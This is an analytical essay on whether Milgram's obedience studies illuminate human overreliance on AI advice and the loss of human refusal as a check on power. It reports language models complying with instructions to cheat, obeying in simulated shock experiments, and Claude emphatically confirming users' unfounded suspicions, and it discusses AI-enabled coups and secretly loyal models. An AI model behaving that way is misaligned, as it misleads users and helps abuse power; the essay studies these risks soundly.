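Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system may have noticed the mistake and gone along with it, or may not have noticed it. Only the first case resembles Milgram's experiments. His participants heard the learner pound on the wall or shout to be let out, and many argued with the experimenter about it. Some doubted that the shocks were real, but it was obvious even to them that the shocks were supposed to be hurting the learner.

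An experiment on doctors shows how different the second case is. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's recommendation for each. They told participants that the system had been right 96 percent of the time in tests, then made it steadily less accurate. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last.

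Participants classified 81 percent of the first ten recordings correctly and 58 percent of the last ten. The system's recommendations for the last ten were all wrong, so participants must have followed about 42 percent of them. Only six people mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so they knew when the system disagreed with them. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's. A doctor who disagrees with the system about a heart can resolve the conflict by changing her mind. Milgram's participants couldn't easily do that,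 because they could hear that the learner wanted to stop.

### Trust in a system that is usually right

People check less when checking rarely finds anything. This is often sensible. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a report from an AI system, and one report in 20 contains an error. A careful checker finds an error about every 100 minutes. If the system improves until only one report in 200 contains an error, she finds one about every 17 hours. She will probably stop checking most reports, and then miss most of the errors.

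Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), and some described becoming less careful. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily spotted defects when the checks failed, but they often missed the ones the checks didn't catch, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general tests that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

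Milgram's participants were more like the programmers whose checks had failed, because the man's shouting was an obvious sign that something was wrong. Learned trust may have played a small part early on, when the shocks brought no complaint. But participants had just met the experimenter and had no past experience of his being right.

People can also trust reliable systems too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automated aids as the aids become more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and judge any error harshly. Someone who trusts a system too little on average can still miss a particular error, because she can't tell from its overall record which answer is wrong.

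### The effort and time that checking takes

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check and may take half an hour to solve. But if an AI system reports that a 300-page contract contains no penalty clause, the only way to be sure is to read the contract. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations from an AI reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain.

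Making a check faster doesn't always make it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing what an AI agent had done. People reading a long log of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer might take the speed and confidence as proof that oversight had improved.

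Time pressure may make people rely more on a tool without making them accept more of its mistakes. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that it increases reliance. But when Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each reasoning question, those who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6 percent for people with no time limit. The limit did make people less accurate, including when they worked without the chatbot.

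Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found something similar among 28 people trained in pathology. Participants estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. Overall, the AI made them more accurate, but they sometimes gave up a right estimate for a wrong one from the AI, at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did make people rely more on the AI, and the resulting mistakes were larger.

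Effort also mattered in Milgram's laboratory. His participants knew without having to check that the learner wanted to stop, but they found it hard to act on that knowledge, possibly because doing so meant confronting the experimenter.

### Fluent and confident wording

A chatbot usually writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review, argues that a fluent recommendation makes people less likely to work out an alternative, and so more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. This explanation is plausible, but the review doesn't measure the effect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports more direct evidence that people are less likely to rely on a wrong answer when it includes words such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the phrasing.

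The experimenter did something similar when he calmly promised that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, but this addressed only part of the participants' worry. A chatbot that confidently gives a wrong diagnosis may leave its user with no worry at all.

### Not knowing enough to check

Some people couldn't find the error even with unlimited time. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may not be able to tell whether the answer is true by rereading it. The pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

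Milgram's participants knew little about electricity, but they didn't need expertise to understand a man asking to be let out. The hospital experiments on nurses are a better comparison for wrong advice from AI, because far fewer nurses prepared an excessive dose when they knew the drug and could talk to colleagues.

People's knowledge of AI may also affect whether they accept its wrong advice, though not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

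The researchers also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for people with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits.

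The survey is weaker evidence of overreliance than it looks, because it counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The people with the highest knowledge scores may have become better judges of advice or merely more stubborn. Few people scored high. The average was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and finds the military group less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training, but people who apply to a military academy and are admitted may differ from the public in other ways.

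Long use of AI could also weaken the skills people need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

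A drop of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it, because the examinations weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. Changes in the patients or the season may have contributed. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, there would also have been fewer growths to find in the examinations without it.

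A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after the researchers took it away. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but that difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

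A modest loss of skill would fit both studies, despite their different headline results. The Polish figures are compatible with a fall of 11 to 47 percent in the odds of finding a growth. The figures for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of 24 percent to a rise of 12 percent. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at rejecting wrong advice, which is the skill an overseer needs.

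### Passing on the responsibility

Milgram's theory of the agentic state suggests that people may also accept bad advice because they feel that the system, or whoever installed it, will bear the blame. But good experiments on this are hard to find. In three studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* found that shoppers' intention to report a billing error depended on whether the cashier was a human or an AI, and that guilt helped explain the difference. This suggests that machines can change how guilty people feel, but the cashier wasn't giving advice.

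If people accept an AI's answers to escape blame, they might do so more when a mistake would be serious. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found a trend toward accepting more of the AI's wrong answers when the stakes were higher, even though participants took longer to decide. But people who worry about a serious mistake may also lose confidence in their own judgment, which would produce the same result without anyone trying to escape blame.

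### Users who treat AI as an authority

Most evidence on authority comes from experiments, but conversation logs give some idea of how people treat AI in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

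The potential for severe distortion was rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts it at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort one of these. Signs of actual distortion were less common. About 1 conversation in 2,100 suggested that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 that the user had acted against their values.

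The researchers mostly couldn't see what people did after the conversation or what their values were, so these rates don't measure overreliance. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance. In severe cases, users openly submitted to the AI, and some called it "Master" or asked its permission to do ordinary things. Severe cases appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Sincere submission may be even rarer, because some of these conversations were role-play, and in others the user was demanding that the AI call them master, which the rating system mistook for the user submitting.

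In the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by role, the AI's most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. This role is closer to having an expert's authority than a right to command. Users who treated the AI as an authority were more likely to show signs that they had been misled or had acted against their values. This doesn't show that perceived authority was the cause, since people in a crisis may be more likely both to look for an authority and to make decisions they regret.

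The low rate doesn't rule out less explicit deference, since few of Milgram's participants would have called the experimenter their master either. But an AI's credentials don't seem to affect deference much. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing the algorithm as extensively tested rather than still in testing made people only about two percentage points more likely to change their answer.

In the logs, Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with them. A user would describe a suspicion, such as that colleagues were secretly watching him, and Claude would emphatically confirm it. Milgram's experimenter, by contrast, pressed people to continue when they wanted to stop. Anthropic stresses that users asked for Claude's judgments and usually accepted them with little resistance. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion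 than to others, whereas many of Milgram's participants were visibly miserable.

Some cases look more like Milgram's. In about 50 instances, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write, and often regretted it immediately, typically saying things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". If they already had misgivings when they sent the message, they overrode their own judgment, though no one was there pressing them to do so. But they may have noticed their misgivings only after the message went badly.

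### What reduces overreliance, and by how much

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar methods "cognitive forcing". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive effect. *AI Watchdog* says it works more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but also reports that three such methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

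Answering before seeing the system's recommendation didn't help with the heart sounds either. On the last ten recordings, people who answered first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, but it isn't a sign of improvement. Answering first should help people who could find the right answer but haven't tried, whereas these participants did try and then trusted the system over their own judgment.

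*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) notes that cognitive forcing can also make people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they are accurate. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and cognitive forcing makes someone reject an extra tenth of its answers regardless of accuracy, those extra rejections will include 19 right answers for every wrong one. Users may not tolerate it for long, either. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

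Evidence is mixed on whether showing an AI's uncertainty helps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research in which hedged wording reduced reliance on wrong answers, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists showing uncertainty as having no effect. A warning can help only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. People will learn to ignore hedges if a system hedges everything, and they will get no warning when it is confidently wrong. People also sometimes accept a wrong recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation.

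Money and feedback together produced the largest improvement measured here. Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 people in their third experiment 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot, they still followed most of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3 percent of them, compared with 20.0 percent among people without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2 percent against 87.6), so they were more discerning rather than just more suspicious.

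This is the closest these experiments come to testing accountability, but nobody had to justify a decision to a supervisor, and we can't tell whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Accountability could also make people accept more wrong advice, if they have to justify overruling the software but not agreeing with it.

Training with known errors also depends mainly on feedback. An employer could slip mistakes into an overseer's work and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. That should help with learned trust, because she would have a realistic chance of finding something each day. But the students Jones and colleagues tested learned from feedback to resist a bad adviser and also became easier for a previously good adviser to mislead. Training would therefore have to include systems that are nearly always right. General instruction may not be enough, since the doctors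 in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

### Why encouraging defiance isn't enough

Participants in the AI experiments often accepted wrong answers even though they could reject the advice without offending or disobeying anyone. If Milgram's experiments were a good model of overreliance, the natural remedy would be to encourage people to reject an AI's advice when they disagree with it. Similar encouragement might have helped a Milgram participant who wanted to stop but couldn't bring himself to say so, but the doctors who listened to heart sounds already knew they were free to overrule the system.

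A pathologist with too many slides needs fewer slides or more time. A programmer who misses silent defects needs a test that exposes them, and a manager who can't read code needs a colleague who can. Encouraging people to speak up helps those who have seen the error and are keeping quiet, especially if their employer stops penalising disagreement.

Some AI errors are hard for any individual to catch. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system about ten patients may reasonably wonder whether she is the one making mistakes. A hospital can judge this much better by comparing thousands of the system's recommendations with what later happened to the patients. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers do part of the monitoring, instead of leaving it all to doctors who are treating patients under time pressure.

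## Human refusal as a check on the abuse of power

The argument about overreliance uses the men who obeyed in Milgram's first condition as a warning, while a second argument about AI depends on people like the 14 who refused. Nobody can take over a country alone, and some of the people a would-be dictator needs may refuse to help. If AI systems did those people's jobs, he might no longer need their help.

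### The argument from refusal

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power" in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers. To stage a coup today, a general has to persuade soldiers to join in. If he had robots that obeyed only him, he wouldn't have to persuade anyone, and he could use other AI systems to replace workers who went on strike in protest.

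Anthropic makes a similar comparison in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. It wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes this passage in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust*, the constitution also absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

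The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing or abusing power has always required many people to cooperate.
2. Enough of them refuse to stop some abuses and to deter others.
3. AI systems will be able to do those people's work.
4. AI systems will refuse less often than people, unless their developers make them refuse.

Therefore replacing people with AI could remove a check on power.

Forethought is mainly concerned with AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that could replace soldiers. But the argument also applies to office work. Suppose a president wants the tax authority to investigate every journalist who has criticised him. People have to draw up the list, open the files and audit the accounts, and any of them might refuse or call a newspaper. AI agents that did as they were told could do most of this work with only a few people knowing.

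### Why high obedience and useful refusal can both be true

The argument that most people obey authority is in tension with the argument that human refusal limits the abuse of power. If most people will give a stranger what they believe are dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter tells them to, refusal was never much protection, and we would lose little by replacing people with obedient machines. If refusal is a strong check, people must be less obedient than the first argument assumes. Anyone who cites Milgram's 65 percent obedience rate in one argument and relies on human refusal in the other has to explain when people obey and when they refuse.

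One could doubt that Milgram's 65 percent obedience rate describes people in general. *Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that Milgram showed how strongly a situation can influence people, but argues that psychologists drew too broad a conclusion about human nature from his results. Even if the rate did apply generally, refusal could still be a strong check on the abuse of power.

Suppose the president's plan needs ten specific officials, each deciding independently and each with a 65 percent chance of going along with it. All ten will cooperate only about once in 75 attempts, since 0.65 to the power of 10 is about 0.013. But if he needs any ten officials and can ask 20, he will find enough willing ones about 95 percent of the time. The obedience rate is the same in both cases, but in the second he can do without the people who refuse.

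Forethought cites a case in which a president found someone to carry out an order after two officials had refused. In October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. But the public heard about the refusals, and after the outcry Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

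People who refuse can also protect others by telling them what is happening. Milgram's procedure couldn't measure this, because a participant who walked out had nobody to alert and the experimenter moved on to the next session.

### When people refuse

Milgram's clearest evidence on what makes people refuse comes from a condition with three teachers, two of whom were actors. When the actors defied the experimenter during the session, he urged the participant to continue without them. Haslam and colleagues, who combined Milgram's conditions, count only 4 of 40 participants (10 percent) who went to the end. In the comparable condition with a single teacher, 25 of 40 did. When the two actors instead pressed the participant to obey, 29 of 40 finished, only four more than with a single teacher.

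The defiant actors may have made it easier for the participant to refuse. They showed that nothing bad happened to people who stopped, and they made refusing less awkward, since he was no longer the only one making trouble. He may also have taken their refusal as evidence that the shocks were dangerous. Some participants may simply have gone along with the majority rather than followed their own conscience, but refusing for that reason protects the victim just as well.

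One person's refusal may not be enough to get others to refuse. In part of Burger's replication, 30 people watched another supposed volunteer refuse to continue at 90 volts, then took over from him. Nineteen of them (63 percent) were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70 percent of those who had seen no refusal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Burger's refuser stopped before the learner had demanded to be let out and may just have seemed squeamish, so we can't conclude that a second refuser is needed.

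Disagreement among those in charge also seems to help people refuse. When two experimenters gave opposite instructions, 4 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. An official whose minister orders something that a court forbids is in a somewhat similar position.

If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people are most obedient when they are alone with a single authority, and refuse more when they can see others refusing. Research on coups fits this pattern. Forethought suggests that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) Forethought cites, describes coups as coordination problems, in which soldiers try to work out which side the rest of the army will take. Soldiers therefore have a good reason to stay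 out of a coup they expect to fail, whatever their moral views, and may join one they expect to succeed even if they dislike it.

People also have no reason to refuse if they believe in what they are doing, as Haslam and Reicher think many followers of tyrants do. In their paper on restaging Milgram's experiment with actors, Haslam and colleagues cite historical research on Nazi officials, including Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. These officials knew what they were doing, believed in it, and were inventive in tracking down their victims. Leaders can also appoint people who share their aims. Refusal therefore probably protects people better against a leader whose officials dislike his plans than against one who has filled the government with believers.

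We can't tell from any of this how often officials refuse. People remember Richardson because his refusal was dramatic, and few remember the officials who quietly did as they were told. But a leader who expects his officials to refuse may never give the order, which leaves historians no refusal to count. The second premise is plausible, but nobody can quantify it.

### Whether AI agents refuse less often than people

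The best direct comparison of people and machines is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Most of its 13 experiments were based on a game in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number, so anyone can cheat.

In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them. The agents were 975 other people and four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent.

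Köbis and colleagues then tried a task more like tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and reported their income, and 35 percent of what they reported went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, people fully complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models complied with about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die game.

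This is good evidence for the fourth premise as applied to those models and small acts of dishonesty, but weaker evidence about abuses of power. The human agents had written instructions from a stranger, with no boss in the room or career to protect, so refusing may have been unusually easy. And a model that will lie about a die roll for a few cents might still refuse to help plan a coup, since developers train their models much harder against serious harm than against cheating in games. The models complied less in the tax task, perhaps because they associated it with well-known rules.

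Warnings reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A company could add such bans for abuses it foresees. But the person abusing power can leave the ban out if he also controls the system's instructions.

Delegating to machines may also make the person giving the orders less restrained. In another of the experiments, about 95 percent of people were honest when they reported their own rolls, but only about 15 percent chose complete accuracy when they could set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial let them ask for cheating without spelling it out. A president might likewise find it easier to ask an AI system to "reduce hostile coverage" than to tell an official to frighten journalists.

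All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But even within the study, newer models weren't reliably better at refusing. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

### Language models as Milgram participants

Several researchers have run a simulated version of Milgram's experiment with language models. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher et al., 2022) reported that 75 of 100 simulated participants went to the end, not far from Milgram's 26 of 40. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the model predates modern safety training.

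Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 open models and found that most reached or came close to the last shock. But in the version closest to Milgram's, one model gave the last shock in 28 of 30 runs, while six never gave it. Together, the 11 models gave it in 65 of 330 runs, or 20 percent, which is much lower than a reader would expect from the title.

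Researchers in Israel got a higher figure with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. According to CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the models continued to the last shock in 79 percent of 80 runs. Afterwards they rated the strongest shocks as the least moral. Ziv Ben-Zion, one of the researchers, concludes that the models understood that their actions were wrong and went ahead anyway. But a model that gives the correct moral rating when asked may not have considered morality when it pressed the switch.

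These experiments are some evidence about how models respond to pressure, but little evidence about how people do. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of Milgram's experiment and its result. A model might continue to the final shock because those descriptions usually end that way. It might also recognise the set-up and treat the shocks as fake, or recognise it as a test of ethics and refuse. Because of this problem, Aher and colleagues wrote a scenario that differed from Milgram's.

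Running one model 100 times is also not like testing 100 people, who differ in temperament and history. *Assessing Social Alignment* tried to create such differences by assigning personalities to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, and concluded that none of them behaved in line with its assigned personality in the Milgram scenario. The choice of personality still had a large effect. GPT-4o stopped at about level 29 on average with no assigned personality, but at about level 6 when the researchers made it as agreeable as possible. A single obedience rate for "GPT-4o" therefore means very little, and it can't substitute for the rate among humans.

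### Making AI systems refuse

The fourth premise allows for AI systems that refuse, and Anthropic and Forethought both want developers to build them. Such systems could in principle be a stronger check than people, because they don't depend on a salary and don't need to see two colleagues refuse first.

But copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision. In the tax authority example, ten independent officials with a 65 percent chance of obeying would all cooperate about 1 percent of the time. Ten copies of a model with the same chance of obeying might all cooperate close to 65 percent of the time, because whatever persuades one will usually persuade the rest. If the model refused reliably, none of the copies would help the president, and he would look for a different model or have someone train one that obeyed him.

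Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person control enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve one person. Without such checks, a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

It is also hard to specify when a system should refuse. A soldier ordered to shoot peaceful protesters faces an easy question, at least morally. But a president and a court may disagree about whether an order is legal, and an AI system may not know enough to judge. Forethought acknowledges that people may not trust a military system to overrule its commanders, and that a system cautious enough to prevent every coup might be much less useful for legitimate work. According to the report, the military AI systems of 2025 only followed instructions,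 and their human operators were responsible for keeping within the law.

Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so it doesn't settle the matter for armies either. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the constitution. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. The military still used Claude in its strikes on Iran soon afterwards, because it had built the model too deeply into its classified systems to remove it quickly.

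In that dispute, the company's leaders refused, and they relied on a contract, not on Claude's training. Abiri credits them for refusing, but argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide how armies use AI, so that the decision doesn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

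## How much weight a contested experiment can bear in an argument

Psychologists have criticised Milgram's experiments since 1964, yet people who write about AI still cite them. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim the experiments are meant to support, because a flaw that undermines a finding for one purpose may not matter for another.

### Four uses of a finding

A writer can use a finding as a necessary premise, as one of several independent supports for a conclusion, as proof that something can happen, or as an illustration of a point that other evidence supports.

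A necessary premise has to meet the strictest standard. It must be true as stated, and it must apply to the setting in the conclusion. If an argument has four necessary premises, each with an independent 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24 percent. The four-premise argument about overreliance uses Milgram as a necessary premise. Its first premise is that *most* people will do what *they think* is wrong, so it needs both a high rate of compliance and participants who believed the shocks were real.

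A finding can be much weaker when it is one of several pieces of evidence for a conclusion. It only has to be more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false. But the pieces of evidence must not all share the same weakness. Milgram's first condition, Burger's shortened replication and the Polish experiments may share one, because participants in all of them could have trusted a university not to let anyone come to harm. If that trust explains the results, none of the three supports the conclusion. Cummings comes closest to using Milgram as one of several pieces of evidence, since she cites his figures on distance alongside other evidence that software makes people feel less responsible.

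One clear case is enough to prove that something can happen, whatever the rate. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses Milgram mainly in this way, to argue that people needn't be bad to do a bad thing. His experiments meet that standard even on a sceptical reading. *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram’s obedience experiments in introductory social psychology* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015) reports Perry's conclusion that about half of the participants fully believed in the shocks and that two thirds of those disobeyed. Applied to the 656 questionnaires, these proportions still leave roughly 100 people who fully believed and went to the end. Some of them, like Mr Batta, may have felt no conflict, but it is hard to think that this was true of them all.

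The primer also quotes Milgram's suggestion that obedience may be "a deeply ingrained behavior tendency". A hundred cases from one laboratory can't establish that about people in general, or prove that a machine can make people obey in the same way. The cyclist who followed his navigation app into a motorway tunnel against his own judgment is better evidence of a machine's influence than Milgram's participants are.

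An illustration only has to be accurate and to resemble what it illustrates. Robbins uses Milgram as an illustration, since her worry that tired users stop checking an AI's output would be just as reasonable if Milgram's recordings had shown something else. But an illustration can mislead even when the writer doesn't offer it as evidence. A reader who pictures a man sweating over a shock generator may expect overseers to know that the AI is wrong and be afraid to say so, whereas people in the experiments on AI advice often hadn't noticed the mistake.

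### The deletion test

Writers can easily misjudge which of these uses they are making. They can check by deleting the finding from the argument and seeing whether the conclusion loses support.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports its passage on automation bias with studies of people using automated systems, including in aviation and medical diagnosis. It explains that people may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. Those studies would support the conclusion equally well whether or not the passage also cited Milgram. Without Milgram, the four-premise argument still has the premise that machines look authoritative, but it gives no reason to think that people will do wrong because of it.

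Pihlakas and Dagohoy used Milgram's procedure to test language models, and their results do not depend on the obedience rates he reported.

The deletion has to include every claim that depends on the experiment. Someone who cuts the reference to Milgram but keeps the sentence "psychology has shown that most people obey authority" is probably still relying on Milgram. It also helps to delete pieces of evidence together, not just one at a time. If two good trials each make a conclusion nearly certain, cutting only one barely changes how well supported the conclusion is, even though cutting both would change it a great deal.

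Authors can also ask why they are reluctant to cut an illustration. If the reason is that readers would be less convinced without it, they are using it as evidence.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide applications for housing benefit, and its staff review every decision. An analyst wants to know whether the reviewers accept most of the system's wrong decisions. Before looking at any evidence, she puts the probability at 0.30. (All the numbers here are invented.)

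She first considers a famous obedience experiment. If it is sound and relevant to the reviewers, its result is three times as likely if they accept most wrong decisions as if they don't. But she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the experiment is sound and, if it is, a 30 percent chance that it is relevant to people checking benefit decisions. The chance that it is both is 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of cases, she assumes that the result was equally likely whether or not the reviewers accept most wrong decisions, which is a ratio of 1. The effective ratio is therefore

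0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3

To apply it, she converts her probability of 0.30 into odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.3 gives about 0.56, which is a probability of about 0.36.

She then considers a direct trial, in which someone planted wrong decisions among the reviewers' cases and counted how many they accepted. She gives this evidence the same strength, 3 to 1, but a 90 percent chance of being sound and relevant. Its effective ratio is 0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.8. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply their ratios:

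| Evidence | Effective ratio | Probability that reviewers accept most wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 |
| Obedience experiment | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Direct trial | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| Both | 3.64 | 0.61 |

In the table's deletion test, removing the obedience experiment lowers the probability from 0.61 to 0.55, and removing the trial lowers it to 0.36. A real trial of the same reviewers would probably provide evidence stronger than 3 to 1, which would widen the gap.

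The calculation also depends on how often flawed or irrelevant experiments produce striking results. Suppose a sound and relevant experiment would produce a result like this 60 percent of the time if the reviewers accept most wrong decisions, and 20 percent of the time if they don't. The effective ratio is 1.3 only if a flawed or irrelevant experiment would also produce it 20 percent of the time. But researchers can adjust a procedure until it gives a striking result, and Milgram adjusted his before the main experiments. If flawed or irrelevant experiments produce such results 60 percent of the time, whether or not the reviewers accept most wrong decisions, the effective ratio falls to 1.1 and the probability rises only to 0.32, so 0.36 may be too high.

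Direct trials need a check for relevance as well. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and where studies did find bias under those conditions, the evidence was much weaker. If the analyst's trial had used online workers instead of the city's reviewers, she might give it a 60 percent chance of being sound and relevant, and it would move her estimate only to 0.49.

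### Why contested findings stay in use

People who cite Milgram in an argument about AI may well have first learned about his experiments in a psychology course. Griggs and Whitehead checked the latest editions of ten American introductory social psychology textbooks, published between 2012 and 2015. The books averaged 7.4 pages on the experiments, and none mentioned any of the criticism published from 2011 onwards.

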